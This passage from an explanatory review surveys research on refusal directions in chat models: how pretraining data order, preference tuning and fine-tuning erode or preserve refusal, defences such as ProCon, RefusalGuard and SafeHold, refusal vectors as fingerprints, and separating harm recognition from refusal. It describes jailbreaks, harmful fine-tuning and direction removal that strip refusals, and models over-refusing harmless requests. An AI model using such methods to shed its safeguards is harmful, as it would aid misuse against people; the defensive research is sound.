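- synthetic educational text

All six then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusal. Next, they went through direct preference optimization on UltraFeedback, a set of paired answers that mainly rewards helpfulness.

The model trained on safety text just before supervised fine-tuning refused 88.2% of harmful requests afterwards, slightly less than the 89.5% for the model trained on ordinary web text instead. Preference tuning then lowered both rates by different amounts. The table gives these drops in percentage points, along with the drop for a model trained without the extra 500 million tokens.

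| Harmful prompts | No extra text | Web text last | Safety text last |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest, unsafe prompts | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The model trained on safety text last began preference tuning with slightly less refusal but finished with more, about 64% compared with 57%. These figures come from counting refusal phrases, and a separate classifier gave a similar difference. But in the released OLMo checkpoints, refusal stayed high after preference tuning. The effect of this stage therefore depends on its data, and preference tuning for helpfulness can remove much of the refusal learned in supervised fine-tuning.

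### What the F statistic shows

Lu and colleagues summarise the divergence among all six models with an F statistic, which compares differences between models with the variation among repeated runs of the same model. With $k$ models and $n$ runs of each,

$$F = \frac{n \sum_c (\bar{y}_c - \bar{y})^2 / (k-1)}{\sum_{c,s} (y_{cs} - \bar{y}_c)^2 / \big(k(n-1)\big)}$$

where $y_{cs}$ is the refusal rate of model $c$ in run $s$, $\bar{y}_c$ is that model's average and $\bar{y}$ is the average over all the runs. A value near 1 means that the models differ no more than repeated runs would lead one to expect. F rose from 3.3 after supervised fine-tuning to 16.4 after preference tuning.

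With six models and three runs of each, the usual 5% threshold is about 3.1. The models were therefore barely distinguishable as a group after supervised fine-tuning, and no single model differed significantly from the one with safety text. The value of 16.4 after preference tuning would occur by chance with a probability of about 0.00005.

The repeated runs cover only fine-tuning, preference tuning and evaluation. Each model was trained on its 500 million tokens only once, so the statistic doesn't measure how much chance in that stage affects the result. Repeating the experiment on Pythia 1B, a model from a different family, makes chance a less likely explanation. Refusal in Pythia 1B fell by 25.3 points after web text and by 10.5 after safety text.

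### Which text protects refusal, and when

Filtered web text and mathematics didn't protect refusal, and discussions of how AI should behave gave little protection overall, so extra text needs more than high quality or AI as its subject. Those discussions contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text did, so the safety text's effect probably doesn't come from memorised refusal phrases. Synthetic educational text is harder to explain, because it gave partial protection, mostly on XSTest. After preference tuning, the model trained with it didn't differ significantly in overall refusal from the model trained with safety text.

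The order of the training data also matters. Lu and colleagues trained two models on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, in opposite orders. When the safety text came last, preference tuning lowered refusal by 2.6 points on AdvBench, 25.2 on BeaverTails and 34.8 on XSTest. When the safety text came first, refusal fell by 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7 points. The later web text evidently undid most of the protection.

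The effect also appears when reinforcement learning replaces preference tuning. Lu and colleagues used it to teach two models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a task unrelated to safety. Refusal fell by 16.9 points in the model whose earlier training ended on web text and by 6.1 points in the one whose training ended on safety text. Both models reached about 59% accuracy, so the difference doesn't come from one of them learning the task less well.

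But the effect nearly disappears at realistic scales. When the same 500 million tokens were added after 504 billion tokens of pretraining, the average protection fell from 9.1 points to 3.0, with a standard deviation of 4.5 across runs. After about 4 trillion tokens, it was roughly half a point. A larger amount of safety text might still matter at that scale, but the experiment provides no evidence that it would.

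Some of the retained refusals are also undesirable. In OLMo, the model with safety text refused more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and a classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two models' answers were. The safety text may therefore have made refusal in general more durable without making the model better at recognizing harm. In Pythia, the two models refused these harmless requests equally often, so safety text doesn't always increase such refusals.

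### What the final stretch says about pretraining

In the OLMo and Pythia experiments, every model learned to refuse from the same fine-tuning examples, but the model's state after pretraining affected how easily later training removed the refusals. These results count against the strong form of the construction account, in which supervised fine-tuning builds refusal entirely from its own data. If it did, earlier text should have little influence on how well refusal survives.

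It isn't clear from the results which of the other two accounts is right. Safety text could strengthen a representation of harm that fine-tuning then links to refusal, as in the connection account. But the increase in unnecessary refusals in OLMo suggests a more general tendency to refuse, which fits the strengthening account better.

Measuring the refusal direction doesn't resolve this either. In a check on one pair of OLMo models, Lu and colleagues found that projections on the direction didn't clearly separate the model trained with safety text from the one trained with web text. Preference tuning had also changed both models' weights by almost the same amount. The protection for refusal may come from how later layers respond to the direction, or from other directions. Ablating the direction in both models before preference tuning would test whether one of them already had more routes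 to refusal.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied timing over a much longer period. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced safety material at the start, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or not at all. The material included the refusal conversations and rewritten web pages from Maini and colleagues. Until they introduced it, they trained the models only on text that a filter had judged safe.

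With ordinary text generation, the base and instruction-tuned models were generally safest when the material began after 20% or 60%. Starting earlier made harmful and safe text easier to separate in the model's activations, especially when the training text also labeled harmful passages, but the models with the clearest separation did not give the fewest harmful answers. An early start was best, however, when the generation method used the labels to discard risky continuations.

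Starting earlier also gave the model more safety material in total, so timing isn't the only difference. However, more material didn't consistently make the models safer. Every version with safety material included it until the end of pretraining, so these results are compatible with Lu and colleagues' finding that safety text protects refusal much better when it comes last.

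## Later fine-tuning: how far the direction drifts and what persists

Many people fine-tune finished chat models on their own data. This often weakens refusal, even when the data contain nothing harmful. In *RefusalGuard*, Asif and Amiri (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on school mathematics problems, and it then gave harmful answers to 34 to 39% of the prompts in three safety tests.

Fine-tuning also changes the refusal direction, but studies describe the change differently. Some report significant drift, while Xu and Sheng (2026), in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, found the direction stable enough to identify which model a fine-tuned one came from. The cosine similarities reported in both cases largely overlap, and much of the disagreement comes from what each study compares them with.

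### Three changes that share the name "drift"

"Drift" can refer to three kinds of change after fine-tuning. The refusal direction can rotate, so that recomputing it gives a different direction, which Asif and Amiri call cone drift. Harmful requests can also project less strongly onto the old direction. They call this directional drift, a slightly confusing name because the direction itself may not change. Finally, since refusal usually involves several directions, the way harmful requests spread over them can change, which they call cone distortion.

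The two-dimensional example from the start of the report shows that the refusal direction can rotate without the projection weakening, and vice versa. Harmful requests averaged (4, 3) and harmless ones (1, −1), so the unit refusal direction was (0.6, 0.8) and the harmful average had a projection of 4.8. Suppose fine-tuning moves the harmful average to (2.2, 0.6) and leaves the harmless one in place. The new difference, (1.2, 1.6), points in the same direction as before, but the projection has fallen to 1.8. Now suppose fine-tuning moves the harmful average to (8, 0) instead. Its projection on the old direction is still 4.8, but the new difference is (7, 1), which has a cosine of 0.71 with the old direction, a rotation of 45 degrees.

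Asif and Amiri measure all three changes against the model as it was before fine-tuning. They extract a few perpendicular refusal directions from that model and put them in the columns of a matrix $B_0$. For an activation $h$,

$$z = B_0^\top h, \qquad \text{alignment} = \frac{\lVert z \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

The length of $z$ is the projection on the old directions together, and the alignment is that length as a share of the whole activation. To measure rotation, they extract a new set of $k$ directions, $B_t$, from the fine-tuned model and compute

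$$\text{rotation} = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\lVert B_0^\top B_t \rVert_*$$

The norm here is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which are the cosines of the angles between the two sets of directions. The measure is therefore one minus the average of these cosines. It is 0 if the new directions span the same space as the old ones, and 1 if they are all perpendicular to the old ones.

The table shows measurements of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct over one fine-tuning run. The attack success rate is the share of harmful prompts, some of them disguised, that get a harmful answer.

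| Checkpoint | Projection (start = 1) | Alignment | Rotation | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 11% |
| 200 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 17% |
| 400 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 23% |
| 1000 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 41% |

The projection falls by about a third, and the new directions have an average cosine similarity of 0.69 with the old ones. A single pair of directions with that similarity would be about 46 degrees apart, and ablating the old direction would leave roughly half of the gap along the new one. Under the strengthening account, later training should mainly change how strongly harmful requests activate the direction, but here both that strength and the direction itself change considerably.

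Projection and alignment are nearly the same measurement. Dividing projection by alignment gives the total length of the activation, up to a constant, and this length fell by only about 2%. So the activations moved out of the old refusal directions and into others, rather than shrinking.

Asif and Amiri don't name the training data for this run, though the content of the data makes a large difference. Ordinary fine-tuning on only ten harmful examples raised the same model's attack success rate to between 69 and 75%. The final 41% in this run is closer to what they found after harmless training. The starting alignment is also surprisingly high, and they don't explain why. Its square means that 83% of an activation's squared length lay within what appear to be four directions out of 4,096.

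The evidence for distortion is weaker. Asif and Amiri turn the coordinates of each harmful request along the four directions into shares $p_j$ that add up to 1, then compute the entropy

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{4} p_j \ln p_j$$

which is highest, at 1.386, when all four shares are equal. Average entropy fell from 1.384 to 1.252 after fine-tuning, while the largest share rose from 0.31 to 0.53 on average. If so, harmful requests came to depend mainly on one direction, and a small further change might be enough to end refusal. But these figures can't all be right. If the largest of four shares is 0.53, the entropy is at most 1.21, which it reaches when the other three are equal, and averaging over many requests can't raise that limit. The starting figures conflict in the same way. The change may be real, but its size is uncertain.

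Another measurement suggests how the damage happens. Asif and Amiri estimated how the training loss pushes activations on harmful prompts, and what share of the push's length lies within the old refusal directions. That share rose from 0.12 to 0.46 over the run. The refusal directions span only four of 4,096 dimensions, so a random push would have a share of about 0.03. Training therefore acted on them far more than chance would explain.

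### Ten epochs of reasoning and dialogue

Before the Llama 3.1 comparison, a different group had tracked the refusal direction through ordinary fine-tuning. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (September 2025), Du, Fan and colleagues trained the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B on 6,659 worked reasoning problems and 10,000 everyday dialogues. They trained for ten passes through the data using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. At several checkpoints, they recomputed the refusal direction at every layer and measured its cosine similarity to the original.

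The direction rotated in all three models, most sharply in the first epoch. This fits Asif and Amiri's run, in which rotation grew by 0.07 over the first 100 steps but by only about 0.02 per 100 steps near the end. Du, Fan and colleagues suggest this happens because the loss is high early in training, so the weights change quickly.

The rotation grew with depth in the two Llama models. In Qwen2 it was largest in the middle layers but still strong in the deep ones. Asif and Amiri measured five layers of Llama 3.1, none deeper than layer 24 of 32, and found the most rotation in layer 16, with less in layers 20 and 24. The two studies may not conflict, since Asif and Amiri didn't measure the last layers, but we can't assume that those layers always change most.

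The models lost much of their resistance to harmful requests after fine-tuning. The average attack success rate rose from 6% to 61% in Llama 2, from 6% to 71% in Llama 3 and from 19% to 69% in Qwen2. Four of the six tests behind these averages use jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a refusal. The fine-tuned Llama 2 gave less harmful answers to plain requests than to jailbreaks. On a scale of harm from 1 to 5, its answers averaged 2.0 and 1.7 on the two sets of plain requests and 3.3 to 4.5 on the jailbreaks. An attack counts as successful if the answer contains no known refusal phrase, so the success rates include some useless answers.

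### The ProCon penalty

Du, Fan and colleagues then tried to hold the direction in place. Their method, ProCon, records how far each training example projects along the original refusal direction and penalises changes in that projection during training. With $\hat{r}^{(l)}$ for the original direction at layer $l$ and $x_j^{(l)}$ for the activation at the $j$-th token of the answer, the loss for one example is

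$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \alpha \sum_{l}\sum_{j} \left| \hat{r}^{(l)\top} x_{j}^{(l)} - \hat{r}^{(l)\top} x_{j,0}^{(l)} \right|$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the answer, $x_{j,0}^{(l)}$ is the activation before fine-tuning, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The penalty applies only to movement along the refusal direction. In the two-dimensional example, moving an activation from (1, −1) to (1.6, −0.2) shifts it one unit along the refusal direction, so the penalty is $\alpha$. Moving it from (1, −1) to (1.8, −1.6) also shifts it one unit, but perpendicular to the refusal direction, so the penalty is zero.

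A mild penalty, with $\alpha$ at 0.1 or 0.2, let the models learn the task. A strong one, at 1 or 2, protected refusal better but interfered with learning. Since the direction moves most at the start, Du, Fan and colleagues also tried a strong penalty for some early epochs, followed by the usual ten epochs with no penalty. The Llama models needed about four early epochs and Qwen2 about sixteen. Mixing 1,000 safety examples into the training data halved the number of early epochs needed.

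The table gives the average attack success rate, followed by accuracy on the reasoning task.

| Training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chat model) | 6.1% / 41.6% | 5.7% / 73.6% | 18.9% / 63.4% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 61.2% / 66.0% | 71.3% / 76.6% | 69.1% / 75.0% |
| Mild penalty throughout | 28.8% / 66.2% | 62.7% / 76.4% | 36.3% / 74.8% |
| Strong penalty early | 20.5% / 66.4% | 37.9% / 77.0% | 33.5% / 75.6% |
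| Strong penalty early, with safety examples | 12.9% / 67.0% | 9.2% / 76.2% | 17.6% / 76.0% |

ProCon protected the models with almost no loss of accuracy. It also reduced the rotation of the refusal direction in all three models, especially in the deeper layers. The version with the early penalty and safety examples reduced the rotation most.

Penalising only the last layer worked less well than penalising all of them. In Llama 2, it lowered the attack success rate to 48%, compared with 29% for the mild penalty at every layer. Protecting the last layer isn't enough even though the Llama direction rotates most in deep layers, perhaps because the changes that matter begin earlier and later layers pass them on.

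### Does drift cause the loss of refusal?

Du, Fan and colleagues argue that ProCon's success strongly supports their view that drift is a key cause of the lost refusals. An intervention like this is better evidence than seeing rotation and harmful answers both increase during training, because anything that changes steadily during training would correlate with the increase in harmful answers.

The version with safety examples can't settle the question, though, because such examples directly train the model to refuse, whatever their effect on the direction. In Llama 3, adding them to the mild penalty lowered the attack success rate from 63% to 12%, a far larger drop than the penalty had produced without them. Du, Fan and colleagues report that the examples also stabilise the direction, but this doesn't show how much of the drop came from the stabler direction and how much from the direct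 training.

Llama 2 is the only model tested with safety examples but no penalty, which makes its comparison cleaner. The attack success rate was 61.2% with neither safety examples nor the early penalty, 35.3% with safety examples alone, 20.5% with the early penalty alone and 12.9% with both. The penalty therefore helps even when the versions with and without it train on the same safety examples. It also helped when 100 of the training examples taught the model to comply with harmful requests. In that test, the rate was 67.1% with neither, 46.4% with safety examples alone, 39.8% with the early penalty alone and 15.2% with both.

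What the penalty holds fixed is less clear. It restricts projections on the old direction at the answer tokens of training examples that are nearly all harmless. Du, Fan and colleagues measure rotation at the end of the prompt, using harmful requests as well. The penalty might preserve refusal by limiting rotation, by keeping projections up, or by keeping the model closer to its starting point overall. A penalty on a random direction would help rule out the last explanation, but the paper reports no such control. In Llama 3, a competing method called SWAT did slightly better than the early penalty without safety examples (31.4% against 37.9%). SWAT doesn't use the refusal direction, and instead shifts more of the training onto parts of the network where changes do less damage to safety.

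Asif and Amiri provide somewhat better evidence, because their main comparison changes only the strength of a penalty and adds no safety examples. RefusalGuard is built on a method that leaves all the weights frozen and learns small edits to the activations instead. If $\delta$ is the edit to one activation, the added penalty is

$$\lambda\, \lVert B_0 B_0^\top \delta \rVert^2$$

so an edit costs nothing unless it moves the activation within the old refusal directions. The table shows what happened in Llama 3.1 8B as they raised $\lambda$.

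| $\lambda$ | Projection (start = 1) | Rotation | Attack success rate | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 41% | 0.781 |
| 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 27% | 0.779 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 12% | 0.772 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 7% | 0.749 |

At the highest setting, the attack success rate is no higher than before fine-tuning. Given the steady relationship, movement within these directions probably contributes to the loss of refusal. But the penalty both reduces rotation and preserves projections, so we can't tell which of the two matters.

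Rotation alone seems unlikely to explain weaker refusal, because a direction can rotate while refusal gets stronger, as it did in the original post-training of Llama 3.1 Instruct and of Nguyen and colleagues' assistants. Refusal requires harmful requests to activate whatever direction the model's later layers respond to, and that direction can change as long as those layers change with it.

Rotation may even result from lost refusals. When a fine-tuned model answers more of the harmful prompts, the recomputed vector contains less of the refusal signal (as probably happened in Bashkir and Tajik) and more of everything else that distinguishes the prompts. The vector would then change direction even if the refusal mechanism had not moved.

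A more direct test would be to add the old direction back while the fine-tuned model processes harmful requests. If this restores refusals at a strength too low to make the model refuse harmless requests, weak projections are the better explanation. If it doesn't, the later layers have probably stopped responding to that direction.

### Harmful fine-tuning of models that write code

In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, a November 2026 study of code generation, Tian, Li and colleagues measured a larger rotation after much less training. They fine-tuned three general chat models and two code models for two epochs on 300 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they computed a direction from 48 harmful and 48 harmless cybersecurity requests. They call it a harmfulness direction because they did not select it by its effect on refusal.

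This direction rotated by 54.4 degrees on average (a cosine of 0.58), or 20.4 degrees with the SafeHold defence (a cosine of 0.94). By the formula $1 - c^2$, ablating the old direction would leave about 66% of the gap along the new one without SafeHold and 12% with it. Without SafeHold, the rotation varied widely between models. It was 72 degrees in Llama 3.2 3B and 69 in Llama 3.1 8B, so the other three models must have averaged about 44.

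The models' behaviour also changed. On three tests of harmful code requests, the average attack success rate was 52% in the original models, 95% after undefended fine-tuning and 23% with SafeHold. The total probability of common refusal openings fell from 0.52–0.92, depending on the model, to 0.03–0.07. Yet a classifier trained on the fine-tuned models' activations could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, so the activations still contained that information.

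SafeHold works on the model's answers without constraining any direction. It reuses eight fixed harmful prompts throughout fine-tuning. One part of its loss keeps the probabilities for the first token of the answer close to the original model's, and another trains the model to write a complete refusal. Tian and colleagues found that activations rotated less when they trained refusal this way, while refusal had survived when ProCon restricted activations. Together, these results show that the direction and the behaviour are linked, but they don't suggest that the direction always changes first.

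It is also hard to tell how much of the 54 degrees comes from the harmful content, because Tian and colleagues report no angles for models fine-tuned on a similar amount of harmless data. The undefended training also weakened ordinary programming ability, lowering average accuracy on the HumanEval test from 42% to 38%.

After undefended fine-tuning, the same models answered 95% of harmful code requests and, oddly, refused 59% of the safe but alarming-sounding prompts in XSTest, up from about 4% before fine-tuning. The training evidently didn't remove their ability to refuse. It may have disrupted the link between a request's content and the response, but the paper doesn't explain the result, and it would be worth reading those refusals before relying on it.

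### Refusal vectors as fingerprints

In February 2026, Xu and Sheng used the persistence of refusal directions to identify which model a modified model came from. Companies and researchers publish thousands of modified versions of open models, often without clearly stating their origin. If a refusal direction survives modification, it can serve as a fingerprint of the original model.

To compute the fingerprint, Xu and Sheng take a difference in means at each layer from about 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts and scale it to length 1. They then average these vectors over the middle 90% of the layers $\mathcal{L}$ and scale the result:

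$$f = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{l \in \mathcal{L}} \hat{r}^{(l)}, \qquad \hat{f} = \frac{f}{\lVert f \rVert}$$

The similarity of two models is the cosine of their fingerprints. The table gives the range across seven original models, from Gemma 2B to Llama 3.1 70B. Quantisation stores the weights with less precision, and merging combines the weights of several models into one.

| Comparison | Cosine |
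|---|---|
| Original and quantised version | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| Original and version with a LoRA adapter | 0.80 to 0.96 |
| Original and fine-tuned version | 0.68 to 0.93 |
| Original and merged version | 0.67 to 0.79 |
| Original and two versions altered to stop refusing | 0.47 and 0.50 |
| Models that different developers trained separately | −0.02 to 0.03 |

In a larger test, the method assigned all 76 modified models to the right family. But the fingerprint is less stable than Xu and Sheng suggest in their discussion, where they write that similarity stays above 0.9 under fine-tuning and quantisation. Only three of the seven fine-tuned models exceed 0.9, and the fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B is at 0.68.

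More drastic changes lower the similarity further. Xu and Sheng compared the refusal directions of several Llama 3.1 8B descendants with that of a quantised copy, which is nearly identical to the original. The cosine was 0.30 for a pruned version, which had many of its weights deleted, and 0.57 for a version that DeepSeek had trained on a larger model's written reasoning. They classify the DeepSeek version as distilled rather than fine-tuned, but it is also a Llama model that was trained further, so their range for fine-tuning doesn't cover all the effects of further training.

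Xu and Sheng describe the two versions altered to stop refusing as the result of attacks that break alignment, but don't say that training produced them. The name of one suggests that its maker removed a refusal direction from the weights. Both also appear to be versions of Llama 3, while the list of original models includes only Llama 3.1. If they were compared with Llama 3.1, part of the drop to 0.5 reflects the difference between the two releases.

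Xu and Sheng suggest that such a drop could reveal tampering with a model's safety. A cosine of 0.5 is weak evidence of tampering by itself, since the model trained on written reasoning is at 0.57 and the pruned one is at 0.30. An investigator could use it only to choose which models to test for refusal.

### Why separately trained models score near zero

The fingerprint works so well partly because unrelated models score almost exactly zero. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* that the residual streams of separately trained models have no matching coordinates. The 500th number in Llama's stream, for example, has nothing to do with the 500th number in Mistral's. A score near zero therefore doesn't show that two models refuse in unrelated ways.

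One can shuffle a model's coordinates, along with all the weights that use them, without changing any of its answers. The shuffled copy would refuse requests by the same mechanism, but its refusal vector would have a cosine near zero with the original's. A high cosine is therefore evidence of shared ancestry, but a low cosine between models from different families doesn't show whether they work alike.

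Separately trained models have a good deal in common that a comparison of refusal vectors can't detect. Tang and colleagues used a measure that doesn't depend on coordinates and checks whether two models place the same prompts close together or far apart. It averaged 0.69 between seven models with no common ancestor, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.46 when they gave the same networks random weights.

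Related models, by contrast, have similar weights. In the same study, corresponding weights had an average cosine of 0.91 between related models and 0.03 between unrelated ones. So the refusal direction may survive for reasons that aren't specific to refusal. Other directions probably survive too, as the truthfulness direction did between the Llama 3.1 base model and its assistants. Xu and Sheng don't compare the refusal vector with a control direction, so their results don't show whether it is more or less durable than average.

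### "Significant drift" and "stable fingerprint"

The two descriptions are based on similar cosines. Asif and Amiri measured an average of 0.69 after 1,000 steps, and Tian and colleagues measured about 0.58. Xu and Sheng's fine-tuned models range from 0.68 to 0.93, and the model trained on written reasoning is at 0.57.

Studies of drift and studies of fingerprints differ most in their standard of comparison. Drift studies compare the new direction with an unchanged one, whose cosine would be 1, while fingerprint studies compare it with the direction of an unrelated model, whose cosine would be about 0. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between random directions has a standard deviation of about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.68 is more than 40 standard deviations above chance and leaves no real doubt about the model's family. But a cosine of 0.68 is also an angle of 47 degrees, and ablating the old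 direction would leave 54% of the gap along the new one. Xu and Sheng suggest accepting any cosine above 0.2 as a sign of common descent. At 0.2, ablation would leave 96% of the gap, so a model could pass the fingerprint test easily even if its original refusal direction has almost no influence on it.

The fingerprint also averages over layers, which can hide changes within them. Suppose, for example, that a model has the same refusal direction at four layers, and that fine-tuning rotates it to a cosine of 0.6 at each one, but toward a different perpendicular direction every time. The average of the four new vectors keeps the full 0.6 along the old direction, while the perpendicular parts, each 0.8 long, average to a vector only 0.4 long. The cosine of the average with the old direction is

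$$\frac{0.6}{\sqrt{0.6^2 + 0.4^2}} \approx 0.83$$

In a real model the effect is probably smaller, because later layers carry forward much of the earlier layers' output, so they tend to rotate similarly. Leaving out the ends of the network makes little difference, because in a 32-layer model the middle 90% excludes only the first and last layers. The fingerprint therefore includes nearly all the deep layers in which Du, Fan and colleagues saw the most rotation.

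The amount and kind of training also matter. Xu and Sheng chose popular modified models, whose makers wanted them to remain useful, and some had changed very little. An adapter for Llama 3.1 8B left the cosine at 0.96, whereas a medical fine-tune of the same model lowered it to 0.73. Du, Fan and colleagues trained their models for ten epochs, long enough to learn the task thoroughly. Tian and colleagues made only 600 updates, one example at a time, but every example rewarded the model for doing what it had learned to refuse. This rotated the direction in Llama 3.1 8B by 69 degrees, to a cosine of 0.36, while the defended version, trained on the same harmful examples, stayed at 0.91. Both would still count as descendants of Llama 3.1 by Xu and Sheng's threshold of 0.2. On the three tests of harmful code requests, the undefended model gave harmful answers to 90 to 98% of the prompts, and the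 defended one to 10 to 26%.

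## Recognising harm and deciding to refuse: two things in one direction

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that a chat model fine-tuned on harmful examples can begin to answer harmful requests while its internal signal of harm stays almost unchanged. A model can therefore carry information about harm without refusing. The standard refusal direction mixes the harm signal with refusal, because harmful prompts differ from harmless ones in both their content and the response they receive.

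Studies that measure harm and refusal separately find that base models already represent harm, and that training that removes refusals leaves most of this information intact. Chat training mainly changes how that information leads to a refusal.

### Two differences in one subtraction

A request can be harmful or harmless, and the model can refuse or answer it. The standard method mostly compares two of these four combinations: harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless ones that it answers. Suppose that harmful content adds a vector $a$ to the average activation, and that a coming refusal adds a vector $b$. If the model refuses a share $p$ of the harmful requests and a share $q$ of the harmless ones, the difference in means is

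$$r = a + (p - q)\,b$$

The measured direction depends on how often the model refuses, even if $a$ and $b$ stay the same. It is about $a + b$ for a chat model that refuses nearly every harmful request, but only $a$ for a model that refuses nothing. On its own, $a$ may separate the two groups perfectly and still have little effect on refusal.

This explains only part of the change that Du and colleagues found in Llama 3.1. With the refusal rates they measured, the difference in means would be $a + 0.20b$ in the base model and $a + 0.98b$ in Instruct. If $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular, the cosine between these vectors is at least 0.75, whatever the lengths of $a$ and $b$. The measured cosine was very low, so something besides the refusal rate must have changed.

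### The end of the request and the end of the prompt

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (July 2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues separated the two signals by measuring them at different tokens. A chat prompt ends with a few template tokens that close the user's turn and open the assistant's. The team compared the last token of the request with the last token of the whole prompt in the chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

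Removing the template tokens lowered the refusal rate on AdvBench from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2. Part of the decision to refuse may therefore form at these tokens, although the unfamiliar prompt format could also have weakened refusal by itself.

Zhao and colleagues next looked at the two combinations that the standard method leaves out: harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. At each position, they computed the average activation $\mu_{\text{HR}}$ for refused harmful requests and $\mu_{\text{BA}}$ for answered harmless ones. They then scored every other activation $h$ by which average it resembled more:

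$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{HR}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{BA}})$$

At the end of the request, activations grouped by whether the request was harmful. Most harmful requests that the model answered scored above zero, and most harmless requests that it refused scored below zero. At the end of the prompt the signs reversed, so activations grouped by whether the model refused, though in Llama 2 this happened only in later layers.

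The source of the prompts may explain some of the grouping by harm. The refused harmless requests came from XSTest, and other XSTest prompts were used to compute the harmless average, so the two could be close partly because they share a style. But a shared style can't explain why the same prompts move to the other group a few tokens later.

The separation is also less reliable for individual requests than for averages. With the default threshold of zero, a classifier using the score at the end of the request flagged 93.9% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 answered, but only 59.3% for Llama 3 and 54.6% for Qwen2. In the two newer models, more than 40% of the harmful requests that got an answer therefore lacked a clear harm signal at that threshold.

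Jailbreaks show the same mixture. The classifier flagged at least 91% of successful jailbreaks that append a string of optimised tokens, so these mostly suppress refusal and leave the harm signal in place. It flagged 42 to 75% of requests reworded to be persuasive, depending on the model, so persuasion often seems to lower the harm signal too.

### Asking the model whether a request is harmful

The difference in means at the end of the request gives a harmfulness direction. Adding it to harmless requests made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of them, compared with 100% for the refusal direction. Adding the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals in Llama 2 and Qwen2. The two directions had an average cosine of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. However, *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B the directions are closely aligned in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late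 ones, so an average over layers can obscure close alignment in some of them.

Adding either direction can make the model refuse, so refusal rates alone don't show that the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore added a question after each request, asking whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A direction that makes the request seem more harmful to the model should produce "Certainly", while one that makes the model more likely to refuse in general should produce "No".

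With harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed many answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". With harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. This is the best causal evidence that the two directions have different roles.

The comparison wasn't quite equal, though. The researchers applied the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they applied the refusal direction to every token in the prompt. The refusal direction could therefore have pushed the model toward "No" as it prepared its answer, regardless of any effect on its judgement of harm. When they applied the refusal direction only to the request itself, it had almost no effect either way. That fits their conclusion, but it could also mean that this direction does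 little at those tokens.

The harmfulness direction also varies more with the kind of harm than the refusal direction does. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, while the refusal direction for the same category averaged 0.89. Subtracting the category's own harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No" for all the test requests in that category. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning changed it for only 32% of those requests, and subtracting an average over all categories changed it for 52%.

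These results favour the connection account, in which many representations of harm lead to a more uniform refusal. But all three models had finished chat training, so the experiments can't show whether the representations of harm or the refusal came first.

### Harm recognition after harmful fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. It began to answer harmful requests that weren't in the training data, but the average harmfulness score at the end of those requests stayed almost unchanged as the number of training examples grew from 50 to 400.

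The connection account predicts this result, but part of the refusal mechanism also survived. The researchers took the average activation for harmful requests that the fine-tuned model now answered and subtracted the average for harmless requests, this time measuring both at the end of the prompt. Adding the resulting vector to the activations for other harmless requests still made the model refuse at high rates, though the rates were slightly lower after more training. This also fits the strengthening account.

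Tian and colleagues found a partial counterexample, in which the harmfulness direction rotated by 54 degrees, though the loss of refusals may explain part of that rotation. Their other measurements show that at least some of the change happens late in the network. When they read the later layers as next-word predictions, the original models' predictions moved toward refusal words, while the fine-tuned models' predictions moved toward affirmative words and code. Their SafeHold defence recovered 63 to 83% of the lost probability that a response opens with a refusal.

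A surviving harm signal may still generalise poorly. Zhao and colleagues built their classifier from just 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, it detected only 34% of unsafe messages with Qwen2 and 32% with Llama 3. In a separate moderation test, adding about 50 examples of the relevant kind raised detection with these models from 20–53% to 83–96%. The activations evidently contained information that the original direction didn't capture.

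### Eighteen models before and after post-training

Comparing a base model with its post-trained version gives more direct evidence of what that training adds. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 such pairs from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They examined what the attention and MLP steps each add to the residual stream.

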